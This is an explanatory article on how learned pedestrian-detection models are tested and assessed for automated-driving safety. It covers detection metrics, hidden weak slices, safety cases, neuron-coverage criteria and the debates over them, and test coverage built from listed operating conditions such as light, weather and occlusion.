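# Targeted testing and inspection of learned perception models for safety assessment

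## How a learned perception model works and fails, and who assesses it

A learned perception model is a program that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian here", and that learned to do so from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Automated cars use such models to find pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs in camera images. A wrong output can kill someone, so somebody has to judge whether the system that uses the model is safe enough. Targeted testing and inspection means searching for the model's errors where there is reason to expect them, in addition to measuring its performance on a broad sample of images.

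Pedestrian detection has become the usual test case for this work. A detector takes a camera image, stored as a grid of numbers, and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It computes them with a neural network, a series of layers that multiply the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, add them up and pass the sums through a simple non-linear function. To set the weights, developers pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian in thousands of images. These boxes, called labels, serve as the correct answers. A training procedure then repeatedly runs the network on the labelled images, computes a number (the loss) that grows with the gap between output and label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The network learns from these examples without a written description of what a pedestrian looks like. In *Essential properties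 for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) built a detector of this kind from a fairly small network and a public dataset of about 82,000 images, taken from 346 video clips of real traffic in different seasons and weather.

### Counting misses and false alarms

A test compares the detector's boxes with the labelled ones. The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For example, a pedestrian's labelled box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. A predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the offset is 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33.

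Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, take the boxes in descending order of confidence score and pair each with the label it overlaps most. They accept the pair as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5. A matched box is a true positive (TP), an unmatched box is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and an unmatched label is a false negative (FN), or miss. Misses and false alarms are both failures, meaning wrong outputs on a given input. The box that sits 20 pixels off counts as both, although it might have been accurate enough for a braking system.

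Suppose a few images contain 10 labelled pedestrians and the detector returns 9 boxes, of which 8 match. Then:

- precision, the share of boxes that are right, is TP/(TP + FP) = 8/9, or 89%;
- recall, the share of pedestrians found, is TP/(TP + FN) = 8/10, or 80%;
- the miss rate, FN/(TP + FN), is the remaining 20%.

Suppose the developers now raise the confidence score below which they discard boxes, and this removes the false alarm and two correct boxes. Precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 60%. The effect can be very large in real detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, on 194,909 pedestrians from European cities, the detector ALFNet missed 7% when they kept every box and 44% when they kept only boxes scoring 0.5 or more. The same change raised the miss rate of another detector, Cascade R-CNN, from 1.2% to 8.1%. A miss rate therefore means little unless it is reported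 with its threshold and the false alarms at that threshold.

The two errors also cause different kinds of harm. The car may hit a pedestrian the detector misses. A "ghost object", as Gauerhof describes it, can make the car brake sharply and unnecessarily, causing a rear-end collision.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A tester of conventional software starts from a written requirement, derives an input and its expected output, runs the program, and tracks which branches of the code the tests have executed. Each of these steps is difficult to apply to a neural network.

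Developers cannot write a complete requirement for a learned perception model. They can state the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, light, traffic and speeds for which they intend the system, but they cannot state what every pedestrian looks like in pixels under those conditions. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that this is why anyone uses a neural network, because a rule-based program would do if there were a full specification. According to *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), development usually begins with requirements for the whole driving system and with test cases that engineers derive from other documents, and the perception part has no complete specification of its own.

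A learned perception network carries out much the same arithmetic on every image, so its code has no branches worth inspecting. A single photograph of an empty road may execute nearly all of the code without revealing anything useful. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "detect children at dusk" to particular weights the way an engineer traces it to lines of a program. Two networks can also reach the same score on the same test and still have quite different weaknesses. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an unavoidable result of using data in place of a specification.

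A person has to supply the expected output by hand for each test image. Labelling costs money, and labellers make mistakes. If a labeller overlooks a half-hidden pedestrian whom the detector finds, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. Abrecht and colleagues note that poor labels can raise or lower the measured performance. The test images also have to be independent of the training images, because a detector tested on near-copies of its training images will look better than it is. Independence is hard to ensure, since consecutive video frames are nearly identical and developers tend to film the same streets more than once.

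### How a good average hides a bad slice

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom 9,800 are in plain view by day and 200 are partly hidden at dusk. The detector misses 2% of the first group (196 people) and 40% of the second (80 people). Overall it misses 276 people, or 2.8%, so its reported recall would be 97.2%. After retraining, it misses 1.5% of the first group (147) and 55% of the second (110). Total misses fall to 257 and recall rises to 97.4%, even though the detector has become worse at finding partly hidden pedestrians at dusk and now misses more than half of them.

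A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, like the 200 pedestrians here. Real detectors perform poorly on some slices. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults across eight pedestrian detectors. It also reports significant bias against women at night in six of the eight, but generally none by day. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors did worse on people seen from the side, which is worrying because such people are typically crossing the road.

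Averages can also make a model look less safe than it is. Willers and colleagues observe that a car travelling at 30 km/h is no less safe for failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, yet common metrics count this error the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

Finding a slice on which a model performs poorly does not explain the poor performance. *Bias Behind the Wheel* also notes that children, and missed pedestrians in general, tend to have smaller bounding boxes. The detectors may be weak on small figures of any age, and miss children more often because they are small. The underlying cause that several failures share is called a fault. Distinguishing the fault from the slice matters in practice because, if the problem is size, adding training images of children would fix it only indirectly. Gauerhof, following the established vocabulary of dependable computing,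 allows a fault to be a hypothesised cause, and with neural networks it often remains a hypothesis.

### Known weaknesses and the path to a hazard

In 2020, Willers and colleagues, then at Bosch, listed nine "safety concerns" about neural networks, which Abrecht and colleagues later refined into fourteen. The list includes label quality and the separation of test data from training data. Five other concerns describe how or where the model itself fails.

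Wheelchair users appear in street images much less often than people on foot, so a detector has fewer examples to learn from and a tester has fewer to test with. The number of such rare situations is enormous, and Willers and colleagues consider it practically impossible to encounter them all just by driving. Rare situations still matter for safety, because risk depends on both how often something happens and how severe the harm is.

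Conditions also change after training, and sensors age. Developers assembled many of the datasets before electric scooters appeared on the streets, and a detector trained on these would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A model trained on images from one camera, one country or a simulator may also receive a different kind of image in service.

A perception model is brittle if its output tends to change greatly when the input changes in ways that do not affect the meaning of the scene. Noise, rain, a slight rotation or a printed pattern that an attacker puts up in the street can cause such a change. In video, brittleness may appear as flicker, where the model detects a pedestrian in one frame, misses them in the next and detects them again in the third.

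The confidence scores are often unreliable as well. A score of 0.9 need not mean that the model is right nine times in ten. Many networks produce the scores with a function called softmax, which spreads a total of 1 over a fixed list of classes, so the scores add up to 1 even for an object that belongs to none of them. Willers and colleagues cite work showing that networks with a very common type of layer can return arbitrarily high scores on inputs far from anything in the training data. The scores may therefore be especially unreliable on unfamiliar images, where a warning is most needed.

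The last of the five is reliance on accidental cues. A model learns correlations from its training data, including ones that have nothing to do with what makes someone a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues give an example in which researchers pasted a guitar onto an image of a monkey and the model detected a person, presumably because guitars and people had often appeared together in training. A pedestrian detector might rely on zebra crossings in the same way, and the problem would stay hidden until someone crossed elsewhere.

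None of these weaknesses harms anyone on its own. Abrecht and colleagues describe the path to harm using the terms of ISO 21448, an automotive safety standard. A weakness lies dormant in the model until a triggering condition activates it. The model then gives a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of their examples, the weakness is that training included no signs similar to a new stop sign. The appearance of that sign at a junction triggers the weakness, the model fails to recognise the sign, and the car does not stop. If the model instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the output is still wrong but the car stops. Testing the model alone can establish this chain only as far as the wrong output. Whether harm follows depends on the speed, the other sensors and the rest of the vehicle.

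The same wrong output can also have different triggers. A detector may miss one pedestrian because of low sun and another because of an unusual coat, and a remedy for the first may not help with the second. This is much of the reason to find out why a model fails as well as how often.

### The safety case and the assessor

Developers write a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with something concrete, such as a test result or a record of how they collected the data. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, give an example of a high-level goal for a pedestrian detector, which is that the system detects every relevant pedestrian early enough to brake or swerve. A good safety case has to say which pedestrians count as relevant. Complete safety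 cases are rarely public, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, with the code, dataset and evidence publicly available.

An assessor is a person or body, independent of the developers, that judges the safety case. The assessor typically did not choose the tests, but has to decide how much the evidence supports. Gauerhof acknowledges that the evidence is usually imperfect, since the tests may leave gaps and the choice of test images may be open to question.

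The phrase "AI function module" comes from the same German research effort as Gimm and Schicktanz's report. Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *KI-Absicherung* (2020) announced a project of 25 partners, led by Volkswagen and with a budget of 41 million euros, to make it possible to observe, evaluate and test "KI-Funktionsmodule" in a more targeted way. *KI Absicherung*, the project page of fortiss, another participant, uses the English term. It means a component of a larger system whose function is learned from data. Here that is the perception model together with the steps that prepare the image and tidy up the boxes. The project ended in 2022. Its successor, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, runs until February 2028 and again uses pedestrian detection as its use case, which suggests that the participants do not consider the matter settled.

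Part of the difficulty is that people describe a hard scene in terms of light, weather and objects, whereas the network works on pixel values. Willers and colleagues conclude that one can hardly tell in advance which situations will be critical for it. Researchers differ on where to look for failures first. Some try to trigger as wide a range of the network's internal activity as they can, an approach known as neuron coverage. Others start from the operating conditions and check that the tests include the combinations of weather, light, place and traffic that the system will meet. When labelling is the bottleneck, testers can use the model's uncertainty to choose which images people label next. Analysts who already have a set of known errors can sort them into groups and look for what the errors in each group have in common. With a simulator or an image generator, testers can alter a scene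 step by step until the detector fails. Researchers who study learned concepts try to find out whether the network represents things like heads and legs, and whether its detections depend on them.

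## Testing to cover the network's internal activity

Neuron coverage is based on an idea from conventional software testing. A test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs, so testers measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed. Some fields make this compulsory. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a standard for space software that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

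*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of 15 neural networks. The inputs executed every line of the code, so the paper proposed counting the neurons that produce a high output instead. A neuron is a small computing unit in a layer that passes on a single number, its output. A neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the layers after it, much like a branch that a program does not take. The same ten inputs produced a high output in at most a third of the neurons, and in under 4% of the neurons in three networks that steer a car from camera images. If no test image produces a high output in a neuron, nobody has observed how the rest of the network behaves when that neuron is active, and that behaviour may be faulty.

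This argument depends on different neurons having different functions, and Pei and colleagues found some evidence for this. In a network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, about 84 were active for any one image. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical network that sorts photographs into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to red things, and it mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. Random test photographs will rarely include a clown. But the example doesn't show that covering both neurons would expose the mistake, because a tester could activate them with a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car, without showing the network a clown.

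### Coverage of a layer with four neurons

Pei and colleagues define neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image. With N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test images and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on image x:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but its experiments use "at least one input", and so does later work such as *RobOT* (2021).)

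A threshold reduces each neuron to two states. Ma and colleagues wanted something finer. They first run the training images through the network and note the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They call the range between the two the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. From this they derive three criteria:

- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections in which at least one test image lands. KMNC = (covered sections, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|).
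- Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a neuron outside its range. If U neurons go above their highest training output and L neurons go below their lowest, NBC = (U + L) / (2 × |N|).
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side. SNAC = U / |N|.

Take a layer with four neurons, A to D. Suppose that on the training images the output of each one ranged from 0 to 10, and that the tester sets the threshold t at 4 and k at 5, so that the sections are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. Three test images produce these outputs:

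| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Ever above 4? | Sections covered | Ever above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 | yes | 3 of 5 | no |
| B | 7 | 9 | 12 | yes | 2 of 5 | yes |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | no | 2 of 5 | no |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | no | 1 of 5 | no |

Two of the four neurons exceed the threshold, so neuron coverage is 50%. The neurons' outputs fall in 8 of the 20 sections, so k-multisection coverage is 40%. Only B's output leaves its range, exceeding the upper bound, so boundary coverage is 1/8, or 12.5%, and strong activation coverage is 1/4, or 25%. To raise these figures, a tester would look for an image that produces a high output in D.

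Coverage figures depend heavily on the settings. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises neuron coverage from 50% to 100% with the same three images. Some targets may also be impossible to meet. Many networks clip negative sums to zero. A clipped neuron whose range starts at 0 can never go below that range, so boundary coverage for such neurons cannot exceed 50%.

Computing the table required no labels, which is useful when people have to draw every box by hand. But coverage would therefore be 40% whether the detector had found every pedestrian in the three images or none.

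Other criteria deal with combinations of neurons, which the clown example calls for. Ma and colleagues record which k neurons are most active in each layer and count the distinct patterns. In the four-neuron layer with k = 2, image 1 gives the pattern B and C, and images 2 and 3 both give A and B, for a total of two patterns. This count stops being informative on large networks. With 5,000 photographs and the 176-layer classifier ResNet-50, Ma and colleagues found 4,999 patterns even at k = 1, so the count was almost the same as the number of photographs. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes stricter structural criteria that require more test cases, and proves that neuron coverage is weaker than one of them. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) lists other related criteria, including one that borrows from combinatorial testing and searches for inputs that activate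 the neurons layer by layer.

### Changing images to raise coverage

Testers can also use coverage to guide how they generate new tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers on the subject, describes the usual loop. A program alters a seed image, runs the result through the network, and uses the change in coverage to decide which images to alter next and how. It stops when coverage reaches a set level or the computing budget runs out. The assumption is that wider coverage makes finding an error more likely.

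Pei and colleagues built the first such program. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and works as follows.

1. Pick a seed image that all the networks put in the same class c, and choose one of the networks, j, at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no earlier test has activated, and compute the score obj(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x). Here F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k that image x belongs to class c, the sum runs over all networks except j, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron.
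3. Calculate the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels, meaning how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This reverses ordinary training, where the image stays fixed and the weights change.
4. Restrict the change so that the picture stays plausible, and move the image a small step in the resulting direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until network j disagrees with the others. Then store the image, mark the neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed.

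The first two terms of the score push the networks towards disagreement, and the third pushes an unused neuron towards activity. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. For step 4, Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change: making the whole image lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, and adding several tiny black rectangles to simulate dirt on the lens.

Comparing the outputs of several networks can reveal likely errors without labeled images. If two steering networks turn left and a third turns right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong, and testers can flag the image without knowing which. However, this method misses errors that all the networks share. For example, pedestrian detectors trained on the same public dataset could easily all be poor at detecting people in wheelchairs.

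The program found a great many disagreements. Starting from 2,000 seeds for each network, it produced between 1,720 and 1,930 for the three steering networks. In one case a steering network that had correctly turned left turned right, towards the guardrail, when the program made the image slightly darker. The generated images covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly picked ones. When Pei and colleagues added 100 of the generated images to the training data of three digit networks, accuracy rose by 1 to 3% more than it did with random or adversarial images. (An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong.)

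Pei and colleagues tested how much of this success is due to coverage. On handwritten digits, they compared three runs without the coverage term (λ₂ = 0) to three runs with it (λ₂ = 1). The program found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the term and 776, 680 and 658 with it, while the term raised neuron coverage by only about one percentage point. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade because the search spends less effort on variants of one error. As evidence, they report that the images became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between a generated image and its seed, and images can move further from their seeds and still fail for the same reason. Most of the program's success therefore seems to come from the disagreement term.

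Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of five image classifiers with ordinary test images, then added adversarial images and measured again. On a small digit-recognition network, adding the images from one attack raised k-multisection coverage (with k = 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. On ResNet-50, a different attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. Because adversarial images expose errors, Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects.

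However, the second measurement used twice as many images. With 10,000 sections per neuron and 10,000 test images, full coverage would require every image to land in a different section, so another 10,000 images of almost any kind should raise the figure. The increase in boundary coverage is harder to explain by the number of images alone, because images that resemble the training data rarely push a neuron outside its range. But it might still reflect only that the added images are unusual. Checking this would require adding the same number of harmless but unusual images and seeing whether coverage rises less.

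### Whether coverage tracks failures

Critics soon argued that the favourable results came from the attacks. In a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, but natural images only sparsely distributed there. If there are errors nearly everywhere, a program that attacks the network while visiting new sections will find errors wherever it goes, and visiting new sections contributes little to its success. They call their exploration preliminary, but their findings are consistent with the experiment in which Pei and colleagues switched the coverage term off.

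The largest test of the idea followed a year later. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that rewards even activity across each layer, so that quiet neurons become active. By varying the strength of this term, the layers it acted on and the other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. They used eight networks, of which four read digits, two classify small colour photographs and two steer a car. They then checked how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets:

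| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (share of attacks that succeed) | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The result on naturalness probably matters most to an assessor, because a missed pedestrian in an image that no camera would produce is weak evidence of how the model will perform on the street. Maximizing coverage also skews the spread of outputs, because some classes activate more neurons than others by default and the program pushes its images towards those classes.

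These numbers are strong evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence on whether a test set that happens to have high coverage is a good one. Each test set came from an optimisation in which the coverage term competed with the attack, so one would expect higher coverage to come with fewer successful attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation and warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they say explicitly that they do not consider it useless. They also point out that researchers have questioned the link between code coverage and defect detection in conventional software, which weakens the analogy behind neuron coverage.

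Retraining is another way to test the claim. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images generated by DeepHunter, a coverage-guided program that alters randomly selected seeds. Coverage rose but model quality did not rise with it, according to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). DeepHunter was also less effective than a plain gradient attack that ignores coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents a tool that computes several of the coverage criteria, and reports that many of them change little with how varied a test set is or how many defects it detects.

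The comparison with harmless but unusual inputs came only recently, and for language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied seven criteria to five such models and compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Coverage had risen because the inputs were new, and whether the model got them wrong made little difference. The figure may not carry over from text to images, but the experiment in *DeepGauge* did not rule out novelty as the explanation for its own result.

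All these studies examine whether coverage and failures are correlated in practice. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection that would apply even to a much better criterion. High coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, so it may show only that the test images share the biases of the training images. A detector trained on one of the older datasets without electric scooters may have no neuron that responds to them, so a test set without scooters can reach full coverage without revealing the gap. Coverage cannot reveal a missing function in conventional software either, but there a tester can at least compare the code with a written requirement.

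### NeuraL Coverage and the order of the tests

Yuan and colleagues defended the approach by proposing a new criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2023. They accept that existing criteria correlate poorly with the quality of a test set, and attribute this to treating neurons one at a time and using arbitrary cut-offs. They list eight requirements for a better criterion. It should describe the continuous output of neurons, their correlations, the distribution of outputs in a layer and the density of that distribution. It should also be able to use knowledge from the training data, run efficiently as matrix arithmetic, update quickly as tests arrive, and have no settings to tune.

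NLC measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread over the test images. For a single neuron it uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean output. For a pair of neurons it uses the covariance, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and near zero if they vary independently. If oᵢ is the output of neuron i and E stands for the average over the test images, then

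cov(i, j) = E[(oᵢ − E[oᵢ]) × (oⱼ − E[oⱼ])]

and the variance is the special case i = j. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all these entries and divides by their number:

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The value for the whole network is the sum of its layers' values. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than the older criteria at both judging test sets and guiding a program that alters images.

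Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (January 2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage criterion. In their view, a coverage criterion should be monotonic, so that adding a test never lowers the value; independent of order, so that the same tests give the same value in any order; and bounded, so that a tester knows how much coverage remains. Neuron coverage and the section-based criteria of Ma and colleagues meet all three requirements, because a section that one image has covered stays covered.

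NLC does not meet the monotonicity requirement, as an example with a single neuron shows. If two test images produce the outputs +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two images with the outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger test set is no worse and might well be better.

Yuan and colleagues had seen the problem and proposed updating the value only when a new test raises it. The result then depends on which images come first. If +10 and −10 come first, the program records 100 and discards the other two. If +5 and −5 come first, it records 25, then accepts +10 and −10 and ends at 62.5. To measure this effect in practice, Kim and colleagues ran the standard test images of two datasets through three classifiers in 20 random orders. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the lowest value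 was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in many more classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A developer could therefore get a better figure for the safety case by shuffling the images a few times and reporting the highest result.

NLC also has no upper limit, so an assessor can't tell from a value of 40 how much is left to cover or when to stop testing. If a test set covers 40% of the sections, the assessor at least knows that 60% are left. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of a neural network is not comparable with coverage of a program, and that developers should make NLC as large as they can.

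Kim and colleagues also question what the number measures. Adding up absolute covariances discards the pattern of correlations, so a layer in which neuron 1 varies with 2, and 2 with 3, can have the same score as one in which only 1 and 3 vary together. In ResNet-50, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, and results for the other models were similar. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs occupy, but admit that this would not solve the three main problems.

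The evidence that NLC judges test sets well is also open to dispute. Yuan and colleagues fixed in advance how a good criterion should rank certain test sets, then checked which criteria agreed. One of their rules was that ordinary test images must rank above images with small adversarial changes that do not alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues tested this rule on 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with a deliberate mistake built in. The ordinary images exposed the mistake in 44 mutants and the slightly altered ones in 46. This small difference, from a preliminary experiment, is enough to reject the ranking as a fixed truth but does not show that the reverse ranking holds. Kim and colleagues call the other half of the original study, on guiding a program that alters images, properly designed.

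Kim and colleagues insist that coverage is different from the ability to reveal failures. A test set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many failures and still cover little. A defender of coverage could therefore say that Harel-Canada and colleagues compared it with something it was never supposed to predict. But the original reason for measuring coverage was that unused neurons may hide faults. If coverage does not help to find faults, its defenders need another reason to measure it.

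### Remaining uses, and the case of object detectors

Kim and colleagues think NLC could still help steer test generators or compare test sets once its lack of monotonicity is fixed, and they recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately. The gain from steering may be modest. Ren and colleagues found that coverage guidance increased the number of adversarial samples by 4.56% according to their abstract, or 3.35% according to their introduction. The criteria did better at measuring diversity. In 26 of 33 configurations they correctly reflected how widely the inputs were distributed, and in 30 of 33 how evenly the inputs were spread over categories.

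Coverage is probably most useful as a cheap check on unlabelled data. If a developer adds 1,000 night images to a test set and they reach hardly any new sections, the network is responding to them much as it did to the existing images, and labelling all of them may not be worth the money. If many neurons leave their training range, the network is responding differently than it did to the training images, and the new images deserve a closer look. Surprise adequacy, a method for choosing test images, develops this idea by measuring how far a new image's activity lies from that of the training images. The assessor learns something about the test images in either case, but cannot infer a miss rate from a statement such as "the tests cover 95% of the neurons".

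Most of this evidence comes from networks with a simpler task than finding pedestrians. Pei and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues tested models that classify images, recognise malicious software or output a steering angle. None of these models draws boxes around objects. The literature is large, so someone may well have tried the criteria on an object detector, but Guo and colleagues still list transferring these methods to other tasks and models as an open challenge.

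Detectors are probably harder to test this way than classifiers. A classifier gives one answer per image, so testers can at least check which neurons were active when the answer was wrong. In a street scene with twelve pedestrians, a detector may miss only one, and a neuron may be active because of a tree on the other side of the road. Coverage measured over the whole image does not separate activity related to the missed pedestrian from activity related to the tree.

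It is also unclear what counts as a neuron. Most image networks slide small filters across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in a DAVE-2 steering network, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 in a network of the same type. The smaller number is consistent with counting each filter once, and the larger with counting each filter at every position. If each filter counts once, a busy street scene will probably activate most filters somewhere, and coverage will be close to 100% after a few images. If every position counts separately, a tester would need pedestrians in nearly every part of the frame to reach high coverage. That variety might be useful, but the tester could check for it more simply by recording where the pedestrians are.

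### An experiment that could settle the matter

Nearly all the studies on both sides use adversarial images to stand in for faults. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also count mistakes in the model's code and badly chosen training settings as faults. They recommend comparing the criteria on real faults or, since nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of these, on faults that researchers deliberately inject. They also suggest using a series of test sets in which each contains the one before, so that it is clear which set is stronger.

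To run the experiment for pedestrian detection, researchers could train one sound detector and perhaps 50 faulty ones, each with a single known fault. For example, they could remove all partly hidden pedestrians at dusk from one detector's training data, shift a tenth of the labelled boxes for another, and leave out children for a third. From a large pool of labelled street images they would draw several hundred test sets of 2,000 images each, some at random and some selected for high coverage. For each test set they would compute the coverage on the sound detector and count the faulty detectors it exposes, meaning those with a clearly higher miss rate than the sound one. All the test sets have to be the same size, because larger sets have both higher coverage and more chances to expose a fault, so the two would correlate even if high coverage did nothing to expose faults. The images have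 to be real, so that no attack algorithm is used in the search.

If the sets with high coverage exposed clearly more faults than the random ones, the original argument would hold for detectors, at least for faults of these kinds. Training would take the most time. Pei and colleagues put it at up to seven days for one large image classifier on a single graphics processor, although smaller detectors would do for a first attempt. The comparison should also include test sets built by hand to cover different weather, light and occlusion. If those expose as many faults as the sets with high neuron coverage, there is little reason to measure neuron coverage, since a list of conditions is much easier for an assessor to read.

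## Testing to cover the operating conditions

Testers list the conditions under which the system will operate, divide each into a few values, such as day, dusk and night for light, and count which combinations of values appear in the test set. An assessor who reads that the tests include no partly hidden child in rain at night can judge how much that matters and ask for the images. A neuron coverage figure doesn't allow this, which is the main reason for measuring completeness by operating conditions. The count also doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid when the developer retrains the model.

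Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, add that nobody can force an individual neuron to have a particular meaning, so they expect less direct benefit from criteria based on the network's internals. They also note that counting conditions fits existing practice. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 highly recommends that engineers derive test cases by sorting inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the system should treat alike.

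### Listing the conditions

CV-HAZOP, a well-known checklist for computer vision, adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, engineers combine each parameter of a plant, such as pressure, with guide words such as "less" or "other than", and ask what the deviation could cause. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, dates CV-HAZOP to a 2015 paper by Zendel, Murschitz and two colleagues.

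The team followed the light from its source, through the air and off objects, into the camera and then into the software. They described these stages with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. For example, "less" applied to the transparency of the air might mean fog. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings, and after a year's work the list had 947 entries. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* gives a figure of over 1,000 and presents the checklist as a way to plan datasets, compare existing ones and find gaps in them.

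The team also tested whether the listed hazards cause errors in practice. Experts outlined areas containing a hazard, such as a reflection or an overexposed patch, in public test images for algorithms that estimate depth from two cameras. Six algorithms made more errors in these areas than in randomly placed areas of the same size, although the difference was not statistically significant for one of them. This suggests that experts can name conditions that are hard for a machine, but it is only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors because none of the six algorithms was a neural network.

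CV-HAZOP treats hazards one at a time. To combine them, testers need a list in which every condition has a fixed set of values. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) gives such a list for a scene in which a child crosses against the lights in front of a car. Its ten conditions include the time of day, haze, the state of the road, shadows on the road, and the contrast between the pedestrian and the background.

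Larger projects use an ontology, a machine-readable description of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. *KI-LOK* (Großmann, Kharma and colleagues, 2024), a report on automated trains by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes one with five top-level classes: the railway system, the actors, the scenery, the environmental conditions and the technical system. A person in this ontology has a position, a direction and a speed. Their clothes may be plain, flowered, checked or camouflage-patterned, or the uniform of the police or a track maintenance crew.

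### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Ten conditions with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations. Few developers could collect and label an image for every one of them, and many systems have more than ten conditions. Three images are enough to cover every value once, but they can miss failures that occur only when certain conditions combine. For example, a detector may find children in daylight and adults in the dark but miss children in the dark.

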